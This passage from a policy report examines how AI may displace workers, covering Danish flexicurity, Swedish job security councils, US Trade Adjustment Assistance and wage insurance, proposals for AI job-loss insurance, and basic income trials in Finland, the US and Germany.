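This gap would matter little if employers kept hiring beginners. There are early signs that they may be hiring fewer in France, which also ties unemployment benefits to past earnings and protects permanent employees against dismissal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment that could be linked to AI. It also reports a first wave of AI-related layoffs in finance and IT, though it suspects some have other causes. The Treasury cautions that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it widely. Still, one would expect a slowdown among the young where firing is difficult, because firms adjust by not recruiting, which barely affects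 existing staff.

Surveys of firms can easily miss a change of this kind, because a firm can expand and still stop hiring beginners. Banque de France (2026) economists found little sign of AI job losses in a survey of euro area firms, where heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. French companies are more cautious about the next few years. Genre and Parpais report that firms in an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French companies expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used it.

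French landlords and banks often ask for a permanent contract, so a young person who gets only temporary work may struggle to rent a flat or take out a mortgage. The French safety net also has a larger gap for young people than the German one, because the national minimum income generally starts at 25. A childless 23-year-old who has never had a job usually depends on parents, or on a youth scheme that pays a smaller allowance to people who follow a program of training and job search.

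## Denmark and Sweden: easy dismissal, income support and organized job moves

German law is designed to keep people in their current jobs. Denmark makes dismissal fairly easy and spends heavily on getting people into their next job, a combination that policy researchers call flexicurity. Sweden protects permanent staff more than Denmark does, but its employers pay for organizations that start helping laid-off workers before their jobs end. Both countries' approaches depend on other employers wanting to hire these workers, which AI could make less likely.

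### What flexicurity consists of

Danish employers can dismiss people cheaply, but they must give notice. The law on salaried employees gives office workers three months' notice after half a year in the job and six months' notice after about nine years. Many manual workers have only the shorter notice periods in their collective agreements. Since AI mostly affects office work, a displaced Dane would often have several months on full pay to look for another job.

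Unemployment insurance then pays for up to two years, at a rate that is generous for low earners and much less so for well-paid ones. Denmark also has an unusually large active labor market policy, on which it spends 1.5 to 2% of GDP, against 0.2 to 0.5% in Britain, according to Bedük and colleagues. Claimants have to attend meetings and courses and keep applying for jobs, or they risk losing the benefit. A government that copied only the easy dismissal would probably end up closer to Britain, where losing a job costs households far more.

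### Insurance for people who join

Unemployment insurance in Denmark is voluntary, despite the country's reputation for universal protection. State-approved private funds run it, most of them with historical links to a trade union. Members pay around 500 kroner a month, and taxpayers cover most of the cost of the benefits. Roughly three quarters of the workforce belongs to a fund. To claim, a member normally needs a year of membership and a minimum amount of earnings over the previous three years.

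In Denmark, people outside the unemployment insurance funds depend on means-tested cash assistance, which a spouse's salary or even modest savings can reduce or rule out. A freelance illustrator who never joined a fund, and whose husband has a job, may get nothing when clients switch to AI images. Freelancers can join a fund, so the gap is partly a matter of choice, but many who skip the fee thought their work was safe.

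Danish graduates are better off than German or American ones because someone who finishes a degree or vocational course and joins an unemployment insurance fund within two weeks can draw a reduced benefit without ever having had a job. This is one of the few rules in these countries that helps when employers stop hiring beginners.

Sweden's funds are voluntary too, and non-members get a lower basic benefit. In 2007 a new government raised the fees sharply, most of all in occupations with high unemployment. Hundreds of thousands of people left the funds, and union membership fell from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008. The link between fund and union membership matters for Hertel-Fernandez's proposal for union-run insurance in the United States. Funds can bring people into unions, but in Sweden both lost members quickly when fees rose, and the people who leave first may be those who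 feel least at risk.

### Chatbots and Danish pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish paper, is the most detailed study of AI's effects on individual workers in the Nordic countries. It links a survey of chatbot use to official records of pay, hours and occupation. In late 2024 Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations to take part, including software developers, journalists, marketing professionals, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces gave usable answers, and the records cover them monthly to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

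The study compares chatbot users with non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't, but the gap was just as large before that date. After accounting for this, the effect on earnings and hours is close to zero, and the margin of error rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from RFBerlin, the institute that published the study, reports that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

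An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects above 1%. The update is a little less precise but reaches the same conclusion, and it also finds one change in the records. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office work, and the movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That comparison overstates the chatbots' effect, since people often change occupation for better pay.

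In the study, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire less or shed more staff, and the same was true for young workers. Early-career employment did fall in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but it fell just as much in firms that had not adopted chatbots. This is the best available reason to doubt that AI caused the whole American gap.

The study isn't conclusive, because everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The results on individual pay therefore leave out anyone AI had already pushed out of those jobs, though the workplace results partly make up for this by including people who had left. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any harm that affects both. If companies start writing their own advertisements with AI, agencies lose clients whether or not their copywriters use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard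 reply that the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked in Denmark.

The larger problem is that the records stop at the end of 2024, when most people used AI as an assistant in a chat window. Today's systems can carry out much longer tasks on their own. The share of Danish firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, according to Kjeldsen's *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn*, a research brief from Aarhus University. Renault (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market*, an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that around a fifth of the Danish workforce was at risk of displacement. Like the American exposure figures, this is a measure of risk, not a count of lost jobs.

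Flexicurity has therefore had little AI displacement to cushion so far. Danish firms could have dismissed staff cheaply, but by the end of 2024 they had not cut jobs in response to AI. The same result would be harder to interpret in Germany, where firms might have kept staff only because dismissal was too expensive.

### Fewer young workers in exposed Swedish jobs

Swedish records extend a few months later than the Danish ones and look worse for young workers. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses a register of everyone in employment to compare occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% among 22- to 25-year-olds and 4.9% among 26- to 30-year-olds, relative to less exposed occupations. It had risen 1.3% among workers over 50.

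The same study examined 4.6 million job advertisements and found that the general drop in vacancies began when the central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Swedish employers seem to have been choosing fewer beginners rather than hiring fewer people because of AI.

The case for this reading is weaker because employment trends already differed a little between exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT, and the researchers couldn't see which employers used AI. Swedish law also makes firms lay off recent hires first in most cases, so an ordinary downturn would hurt young workers too. Finnish researchers who used the same method on their own country's records found no effect on young workers. It's hard to say why two neighbors with similar economies would differ, so the Swedish figure deserves some caution until someone can explain it.

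### Help that starts before the job ends

Employers and white-collar unions set up Sweden's first job security council in 1974. Unions and employers' organizations run the councils together, and employers fund them through a levy of well under 1% of payroll, set in collective agreements. When a company gives workers notice, the council assigns each of them an adviser who helps with applications, contacts and short courses. Some councils also top up the state's unemployment benefit.

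In October 2022 the state made this help close to a general right. A public organization now offers basic help to people whose employers have no collective agreement, and the state partly reimburses employers who pay into a council. The help lasts up to a year and also covers people whose temporary contracts end or who lose their jobs through illness. Another 7,000 people a year get advice on their skills while still employed. The same reform loosened dismissal law. For example, it lets every employer exempt three people from the rule that recent hires go first. Unions and employers negotiated the reform as a package in which workers gave up some job protection in return for more help moving to a new job.

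*Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, a February 2026 follow-up by the government agency Kammarkollegiet, gives the first figures covering nearly all the councils. About 111,000 people started receiving transition help between October 2022 and September 2025, or 37,000 a year, and nine in ten had lost their jobs to redundancy. In the typical redundancy case, help began 60 to 80 days before the last day at work. People on temporary contracts typically started around their last day, since many learn late whether the employer will renew their contract.

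| Why the job ended (help started in 2023) | Never unemployed | Unemployed, then in work or studying | Unemployed, no work or studies by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Temporary contract ran out | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Illness | 29% | 41% | 30% |

Those who became unemployed before finding a new job typically took three months to find one, or four if they had left their old job because of illness. These are good figures for a country where unemployment was above 8% in 2024 and 2025, but they slightly overstate the results, because "never unemployed" includes people who retired, fell ill or dropped out of the records. The quality of the new jobs is less certain. More than nine in ten of those helped had held a permanent job, but only 37 to 41% had a recorded permanent job when the help ended. Another 13 to 16% had temporary work, and around a fifth were still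 getting help after a year.

### An easy group to place?

The councils' clients are easier to place than the average unemployed Swede. Between 91 and 95% had held permanent jobs, compared with 84% of all Swedish employees. People on temporary contracts make up about 14% of employees but only 3 to 7% of those who got help, because they either don't know about it or haven't worked long enough to qualify. People under 26 are among the smallest groups of clients, although AI seems to have affected them first.

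About 6% of redundant workers left the program in its first week, and only 2 to 2.5% left in any later week. Kammarkollegiet suggests that a number of the early leavers would have found work without an adviser. The report is descriptive and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the 51% is due to the councils. It does show that the system reaches a large number of people early, whereas most public job centers meet people only after the job has ended.

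The northern town of Skellefteå will be a harder test. The battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt there in March 2025, and nearly 5% of the town's working-age residents started receiving transition help in the first half of that year. They had similar skills and were all looking for work at once, and the largest employer that wanted those skills had gone. Translators or customer service staff may one day be in the same position across a whole country.

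### A grant for studying in mid-career

The 2022 reform also created a grant for adults who want to study mid-career. Regeringen's *Omställningsstudiestöd för flexibilitet, omställningsförmåga och trygghet på arbetsmarknaden* proposed support for up to 44 weeks of full-time study, through a grant and a loan that depend on the income the student gives up. Applicants must be at least 27 and have worked for eight of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months. They don't have to be unemployed, so a copywriter who sees demand for their work falling can retrain before being laid off.

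The grant replaces 80% of earlier pay, counting pay only up to a ceiling, which was about 26,600 kronor a month when the scheme began. That made the maximum grant about 21,300 kronor a month, or 56% of the average Swedish wage. Several councils pay a supplement to people covered by their agreements. Forty-four weeks is enough for a year of college or a short vocational program, but not for a three-year nursing degree.

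Applications far exceeded the scheme's funding from the start. *Längtan efter livslångt lärande* (2023), a report by Omställningsfonden, the council for municipal and regional employees, counted more than 47,000 applicants when there was money for nearly 9,000. CSN, the agency that pays student aid, didn't have the staff to process them all, so part of the money went unused while people waited. By the end of 2024, according to CSN, 68,900 people had applied and 61,700 had received a decision. Of those decisions, 23% were approvals, or about 14,000 people in a little over two years.

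Delay matters a great deal to applicants who must agree on leave with an employer before term starts. One cause of the delay is that CSN has to ask the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) to establish each applicant's yearly income. In Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd* (2026), the agencies told the government that they had found no further cost-effective way to speed this up.

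The typical recipient is a woman in her forties. In CSN's *Statistik över personer som har fått bifall på ansökan om omställningsstudiestöd* (2024), which covers the first three application rounds, 1,757 of the successful applicants were aged 40 to 44 and only 19 were under 30. The work requirement makes this age pattern almost inevitable, and younger Swedes can use ordinary student aid, which is smaller and consists mostly of loans. The scheme suits experienced workers whose occupations are shrinking, as its designers intended. The figures so far cover applications and payments, and it will take some years of earnings records to show whether a year of study led to better jobs.

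### Does active labor market policy work?

Active labor market programs help on average, but slowly. The 2018 review by Card, Kluve and Weber, which Bedük and colleagues cite, combined more than 200 studies from around the world and found little effect in the first year but clearer gains two or three years later, especially from programs that taught skills. The gains are delayed because people search less for work while they are on a course. Bedük and colleagues also cite a comparison of European countries in which spending on active labor market policy explained a good part of the differences in how much laid-off workers lose.

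In a 2005–2006 experiment, job centers in two Danish counties gave newly unemployed people born in the first half of any month an intensive program of meetings, a job-search course and later compulsory activity. People born in the second half got the normal service. Graversen and van Ours (2008) found that half of the first group had left unemployment after 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the second group. Because the half of the month in which people are born is unrelated to their employability, this is strong evidence that the program helped participants leave unemployment sooner.

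Part of the participants' gain came at the expense of other job seekers. Gautier and colleagues (2018) found that unemployed people in the same counties who were not in the program took longer to find work than before, relative to the rest of the country. They calculated that a national version would do more harm than good, even though it would look worthwhile if only participants' gains were counted. The councils' results may hide a similar effect, because an adviser who gets a client's application in two months early may only be moving that client ahead of another applicant.

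### Cuts and new rules

Much of what people admire about the Nordic systems describes rules that governments have since changed.

| Country | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Longest unemployment benefit halved, from four years to two | Decided in 2010 |
| Denmark | New graduates get one year instead of two, and a lower rate after three months if they are under 30 and childless; people with long work records get more in their first three months | May 2023 |
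| Denmark | Municipalities no longer have to run job centers; planned savings of nearly 3 billion kroner a year | Agreed in April 2025 |
| Finland | Allowance for employees on study leave abolished | August 2024 |
| Finland | Twelve months of work to qualify instead of six; benefit falls by a fifth after eight weeks and by a quarter after 34 | September 2024 |
| Sweden | Earnings count instead of hours; benefit drops from 80% of pay to 70% after 100 days and 65% after 200, up to a ceiling | October 2025 |
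| Sweden | Study grant for unemployed people with little schooling abolished | January 2026 |

The Finnish cuts go furthest. Until 2024, Finns who lost a first job after eight months had a right to earnings-related benefit. They no longer do, and neither do workers in the same position in Germany. The moderate Finnish income losses in Bedük's study come from layoffs before 2018, so they understate what a newly displaced Finn would lose. Finland also abolished its support for employees on study leave less than two years after Sweden introduced its own.

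Sweden's last change removed a study grant for unemployed people who never finished school. It came through Regeringen's *Utgiftsområde 15*, the study-aid part of the 2026 budget bill, and parliament's education committee endorsed it in Utbildningsutskottet's *Utgiftsområde 15 Studiestöd*. The mid-career grant survived, so a Swede with a long work record can still get most of a modest salary to study.

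Denmark's savings on job centers come to about 0.1% of GDP, so the country will still spend far more than Britain on active labor market policy. Its graduate rule is more worrying because it halved the period of support for graduates, the group that AI seems to reach first. The change came a few months after ChatGPT's release, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Could another country copy it?

About two thirds of Danish and Swedish employees belong to a union, compared with a tenth of American employees. Tax revenue is over 40% of GDP in both Nordic countries and about a quarter in the United States. A union that runs an unemployment fund and helps govern a job security council can accept easier dismissal because it knows what its members will get in return. Where unions are weak, a government could make dismissal easier, then drop the income support and help with job moves a few years later.

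The job security councils are the easiest part for other countries to adopt. They cost employers a fraction of a percent of payroll, and a public organization in Sweden already offers the same help to workers without a collective agreement. The councils need notice periods so that help can begin before the job ends. American federal law requires 60 days' notice only for large layoffs at firms with at least 100 employees, so a worker laid off with four others usually gets no such period. Notice periods in Britain and Germany are long enough.

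Denmark's voluntary unemployment insurance would be hard to copy elsewhere. It works there because the state pays most of the cost and joining is a habit. An American version without a large subsidy would probably attract people who expect to lose their jobs, and the fees would rise until few others saw a reason to join.

### When nobody is hiring

Flexicurity had its best years during labor shortages, and the Danish government is still planning for a shortage. According to the IMF's *Denmark* (2026), the government wants 35,000 more full-time workers by 2035, partly because an aging population needs more care. The IMF's *Denmark* (2025) credits flexicurity with moving workers between sectors effectively, but recommends closely monitoring how digital technology affects jobs.

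Swedish unemployment rose from under 2% in 1990 to over 8% in 1993, and the government put very large numbers of people on courses and subsidized work. Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2001) reviewed the evaluations and concluded that training in that decade did not seem to have improved participants' chances of a job. Subsidized jobs helped some participants but pushed out ordinary jobs. Card, Kluve and Weber, by contrast, found that programs were more likely to help in recessions. Both findings can be right. People in training miss few job openings during a recession, but training can still do poorly if a government expands it too fast and uses it to keep people eligible for benefits, as Sweden did.

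Denmark's shorter benefit period applied to people who had lost their jobs in the slump after the financial crisis, and tens of thousands used up their insurance in 2013 and 2014. Some found work, some moved to cash assistance, and those with a working spouse often received no benefits.

Greve (2019), in *The digital economy and the future of European welfare states*, argues that technological unemployment would also strain public finances, particularly in the Nordic countries, because they depend on taxing workers and would lose that revenue just as more people claimed benefits. Liberal welfare states promise less support, so they would have less to pay for.

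AI is more likely to empty some occupations than to stop all hiring. Denmark could be short of care workers while it has more marketing professionals than it needs. Help with job searches would be of little use then, and retraining would become the main task. The shift would also mean persuading people to take jobs that pay less than their old ones, and neither the Danish benefit nor the Swedish grant makes up the difference once they start.

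## Aid for workers displaced by one named cause: from trade to AI

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for people who lost work to foreign competition. From 2002 to 2022, the program paid some workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower one in a new job. These workers had to be at least 50 and have lost the old job because of imports. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have suggested TAA as a model for helping people who lose work to AI.

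According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), the program was meant to help workers move into other jobs, compensate them, and reduce pressure on Congress to restrict imports.

### How a plant qualified

Workers qualified as a group. Three colleagues, their union, their employer or a state job center could file a petition with the Department of Labor. An investigator then collected the company's sales and production figures and could ask its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. If customers had switched, or if the company had moved the work abroad, the department certified the group. Any member of the group whom the company laid off between one year before the petition and two years after the decision could then apply for benefits.

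The law required imports to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which it defined as being an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other.

Under the original 1962 law, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), a history written for Equitable Growth. Congress relaxed the test in 1974 and gave the government 60 days to decide. Officials then certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

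Approval still depended heavily on who was in office. Officials approved 81% of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, when the Reagan administration took a harder line. Changes in trade can't plausibly explain a drop that large.

### What workers received and how many got it

After Congress expanded the program in 2009, a certified worker could get:

- free training, with weekly payments for up to two and a half years while attending it
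- money for job searches and for moving to another area
- a tax credit for health insurance, which covered 72.5% of the premium in its last years
- wage insurance from the age of 50, which is the payment described above

For the designer's family, the tax credit would have cut the COBRA bill from $2,406 a month to about $660.

Few of the people displaced by imports received any of this aid. TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs around that time. At its 2004 to 2006 pace, TAA would have covered 910,000 workers in seven years, including those who lost jobs to imports from other countries.

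Certification didn't guarantee retraining either. When the bottle maker Owens-Illinois closed its plant in Clarion, Pennsylvania, the government certified all the workers. Six years later, about 35 of them had gone back to college, finished a degree or completed vocational school, according to National Skills Coalition's *How the Losers in America's Trade Policies Got Left Behind*. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of TAA trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

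Congress let the program's authorization lapse in mid-2022. The Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers, so only those certified earlier can still draw benefits. The second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains.

### Did the training pay off?

Critics most often cite a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor. Four years after their layoffs, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed people outside the program, but they had lost so much income while training that they were worse off overall. Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, not counting any gains from freer trade that the program made possible.

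Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a cleverer comparison. Some TAA investigators approve far more petitions than others, even in the same industry, and which investigator handles a petition is close to random. Hyman used 20 years of Census Bureau records to compare workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators. The calculation works roughly like this:

gain per participant = (difference in average earnings between the two groups) ÷ (difference in the share of each group that entered the program)

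Hyman estimated that the program raised participants' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in income while on their courses. The yearly gain shrank over time, but only in states where training was short. The estimate comes from comparing workers whose cases went to more and less lenient investigators. For example, if lenient investigators brought ten more workers in every hundred into the program, and average earnings among all the workers in their cases were $5,000 higher over ten years, those ten workers would account for the whole difference, a gain of about $50,000 each.

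Hyman's result is probably more reliable than Mathematica's. Mathematica's comparison group may have come from healthier industries, and its study period overlapped with the Great Recession. But Hyman's investigator method measures the effect only in borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. Workers with obvious claims may have gained more or less.

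### Paying people to take a worse job

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay, when unemployment insurance stops. The TAA version began as a pilot in 2002 and became a permanent part of the program in 2009 (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

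A later study by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above the minimum age of 50 for wage insurance with otherwise very similar workers just below it. Leibenluft reports that wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17% in the two years after the layoff. The effect then faded to zero, but people earned $18,000 more in total over four years because they returned to work earlier. The researchers calculated that the government recovered more than it spent on the scheme.

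That last result may not hold for a general scheme. People on TAA could draw weekly payments for years, so the government saved a lot when one of them took a job early. It would save much less if a laid-off copywriter with at most 26 weeks of unemployment insurance did the same. The study also provides little evidence about younger workers, for whom a quick return to a badly paid job could mean missing training that would raise their earnings for decades.

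### Did aid soften the backlash against trade?

Three studies cited by Leibenluft suggest that it did, a little. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses to foreign competition than for other job losses, and that the effect was larger where the government had rejected a larger share of TAA applicants. Margalit also checked whether this was because officials had rejected more applicants in Democratic-leaning counties, and found that they hadn't.

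Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found, in 25 years of data, fewer requests for tariff protection in counties with a record of successful TAA petitions. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump won a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016 where TAA approval rates had been higher, in both the Republican primaries and the general election.

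These studies compare places, so they can't show whether the people who got help were the ones who voted differently. Unions are another possible explanation, since they filed many of the petitions and also influence how their members vote. Still, the studies agree, and Margalit's result suggests a danger in tying aid to the cause of a job loss. Any program with a cause test will refuse many applicants, and people who lose a job and are then told they don't qualify may be angrier than if nobody had promised them anything.

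### Wage insurance for everyone

The economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance at Brookings for many years. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented it as a policy both parties could support. President Obama proposed a version that year, but Congress didn't act on it. In October 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* added new details and cost estimates.

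In 2001, Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed a version of this insurance without a cause test. Anyone who permanently lost a job after at least two years with the employer could qualify. Payments would start with the new job, cover half the drop in pay up to $10,000 a year, and end two years after the layoff. Someone who took a year to find work would get only one year of payments, a limit meant to encourage people to search quickly. Kletzer and Litan estimated that the program, including temporary help with health insurance, would have cost under $4 billion a year in the low-unemployment economy of the late 1990s.

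The table applies the TAA rules and the 2001 design to three hypothetical people. The first two find new jobs four months after their layoffs.

| | Old and new pay | TAA wage insurance | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator, 54, laid off because of imports | $46,000, then $36,000 | $10,000 | $8,333 |
| Graphic designer, 42, laid off because of AI | $90,000, then $62,000 | Nothing | $16,667 |
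| Graduate, 23, never hired | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The designer fails every part of the TAA test: age, cause and the pay of the new job. Under the 2001 design she would receive $833 a month for 20 months, a little over a fifth of the roughly $77,000 she would otherwise lose over the two years. If the cap had kept up with inflation since 2001, it wouldn't limit her payment, and she would get $23,333 in total.

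Wage insurance pays only workers who find a new job, so if AI pushed many designers out at once, those who didn't find other work would get nothing from the scheme. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up half of a worker's lost pay, although a two-year limit reduces that risk.

### Insurance for AI job losses only

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a separate fund for people displaced by AI. Everyone would have to join, including freelancers and gig workers, who would pay in through their quarterly taxes. The size and length of the benefit would depend on a worker's earlier earnings, chances of finding new work and the amount of retraining needed. Companies that use a lot of AI would contribute more. Anyone who earned over $400,000 a year within five years of drawing benefits would pay some of that income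 back.

Covering freelancers would improve on unemployment insurance. The funding plan is less convincing. Few recipients would ever earn $400,000, so repayments would raise little. By the proposal's own account, higher contributions could discourage small firms from using AI. The contributions would also be hard to target, because a hospital that uses AI heavily while hiring more nurses could pay more than a call center that uses one program to replace half its staff.

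The proposal gives no benefit amounts and no test for whether AI caused a job loss. It could partly avoid needing a test, because a benefit based on how hard it is to find new work doesn't depend on why the old job ended.

### Proving that AI did it

Trade investigators could check customs statistics and ask a steel mill's customers where they now bought their steel. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI. Companies also cut jobs for several reasons at once, and the count of AI layoffs depends on what they choose to announce.

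Employers know best why they cut a job, but they would have reasons to misreport it. If admitting to automation raised their contributions, they would blame weak sales. If taxpayers paid for the scheme and AI layoffs came with better benefits, a company and its departing staff would both gain by blaming AI.

Some people lose work because of AI that their employer doesn't use. For example, a translation agency may close because its clients have started using chatbots. TAA investigators handled the same problem in trade by looking at what customers bought as well as what the employer did. This would be harder for a translation agency, which may have hundreds of small customers rather than the dozen large ones a steel mill may have, and some of them may simply be translating less than before.

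Screening is harder still because so few claimants would qualify. Goldman's count works out at about 5,000 AI layoffs a month, and Americans file around 900,000 new unemployment claims a month, so roughly one claimant in 180 would be eligible. The count probably misses many cases, but even if the true number were ten times as high, officials would still have to reject 17 of every 18 claimants.

Leibenluft suggests presuming that anyone laid off from a high-risk occupation qualifies, which would be fast and need little paperwork. This would also cover people who lost their jobs for other reasons. He accepts this because they need help too, and he thinks TAA's designers spent too much effort on keeping the wrong people out. But somebody would have to decide which occupations are high-risk. Customer service would be an easy choice, but software developers would be harder, because the most experienced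 ones have mostly kept their jobs. A list that looked right in 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

In the 1960s, some unions and companies negotiated "automation funds" for workers whose jobs were disappearing. Proving the cause of a job loss was less of a problem for these funds, because the labor representatives, managers and outside experts who ran them knew which jobs the company was cutting and why. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, early efforts to help workers went badly, and the fund's leaders improved them by combining retraining with money for relocation. But few of the office workers AI affects have a union that could negotiate such a fund.

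None of these methods reaches people whom employers never hired. A TAA petition needed a group of laid-off workers, and a company that stops recruiting graduates has no such group. The company may not know how many people it would otherwise have hired. The gap existed under TAA too, since a teenager who would have gone to work at the Clarion plant had no claim when it closed. It matters more for AI because the shortfall among young workers in the Stanford data came mainly from reduced hiring.

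### A program with AI in its name

The Economic Policy Institute has reservations about a stand-alone AI program besides the difficulty of deciding who qualifies. Beech also lists the resources it would need, the roles of the different parties involved, and the risk that Congress would fail to renew it. TAA illustrates the last risk, since Congress never repealed it but let it lapse, and no new worker has qualified since then.

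A new program also takes time to work. In 2020 Congress set up three temporary additions to unemployment insurance. The Department of Labor issued its first instructions to the states within days but, according to NELP, had to revise them several times as problems came up. A program that Congress created only after AI layoffs had surged would probably start just as badly, with the added work of checking the cause of each layoff.

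Conservatives such as Solon and Gramm object to the whole idea, arguing in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The low take-up of TAA supports the first claim, but Hyman's findings suggest that TAA helped many of those who received it. The second claim is weakest for wage insurance, which pays only people who are working.

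The case for a named program is mostly political. Public opinion on AI has turned sharply negative over the past year, as Brookings notes, so a bill to help workers displaced by AI may win votes that a general rise in benefits would not. TAA's history offers some support for this. Kennedy's promise of adjustment aid helped him win organized labor's support. In 1973 Nixon proposed phasing out TAA in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone, but a year later Congress made TAA more generous instead. A named cause also suggests who should pay. The 1974 law provided for a trust fund that would have grown with imports, though the government never set it up. Leibenluft proposes taxing the companies that profit most from AI.

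But TAA was easy to pass partly because politicians wanted lower tariffs, and they lost interest in TAA once they had them. Leibenluft proposes using worry about AI to win better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those in shrinking occupations. Several current plans come close to this. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would raise unemployment benefits for everyone and extend them automatically when layoffs increase. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed tiers of support that depend on how large the disruption becomes. The Wyden bill also ties its longer benefits to the unemployment rate. Only its "transition wages" for retraining would require officials to decide whether technology had cost someone a job.

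A tax on AI companies could pay for benefits that any laid-off worker can claim. But most of the money would then go to people whom AI had not displaced, and the companies would object to this.

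## Basic income or guaranteed work, and how to pay when wages shrink

Unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance are designed for displaced workers who will soon take another job. If AI permanently removes some kinds of work, part of the workforce will need support that doesn't run out. One proposal is basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Another is a job guarantee, under which the government would offer a paid job to anyone who wants one. Neither depends on a work record, so both would reach the graduates and freelancers whom unemployment insurance misses.

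### Three trials of unconditional cash

In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 people picked at random from those on its lowest unemployment benefits. The payment was about the same size as the benefit it replaced, but recipients no longer had to look for work and could keep the money if they found a job. Jouko Verho and colleagues (2022) calculated that this cut the share of a new full-time salary lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. Recipients still worked no more days in the first year than other claimants. In the second year they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened the rules for everyone else, which may explain the difference. Recipients also reported higher life satisfaction, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

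The American nonprofit OpenResearch, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results in 2024. People who got $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labor force, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not move into better jobs.

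The German trial ran from 2021 to 2024 and paid €1,200 a month to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600. More than two million people volunteered. The researchers sorted similar volunteers into groups of 32 and drew two from each group to get the money. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients, funded by about 140,000 private donors. The wellbeing analysis compares 107 of them with 1,580 people who received only a fee for answering surveys.

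*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether the German recipients worked or on how often they moved into or out of jobs. It estimated a small shift toward part-time work, not statistically distinguishable from zero, that would cost the government about €90 a month per recipient in lost revenue, or 7.5% of the payment. The broadcaster DW reported that recipients changed jobs significantly more often than the comparison group, but the paper, which also used official records, did not find this.

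| | Finland, 2017–18 | United States, 2020–23 | Germany, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people living alone, mostly on modest pay |
| Monthly payment | €560, replacing a benefit | $1,000, on top of income | €1,200, on top of income |
| Effect on work | None in year one, about six more days in year two | 1.3 fewer hours a week | No change in employment |
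| Effect on wellbeing | Higher life satisfaction, from a weak survey | No lasting gain in mental health | Large gain that outlasted the payments |

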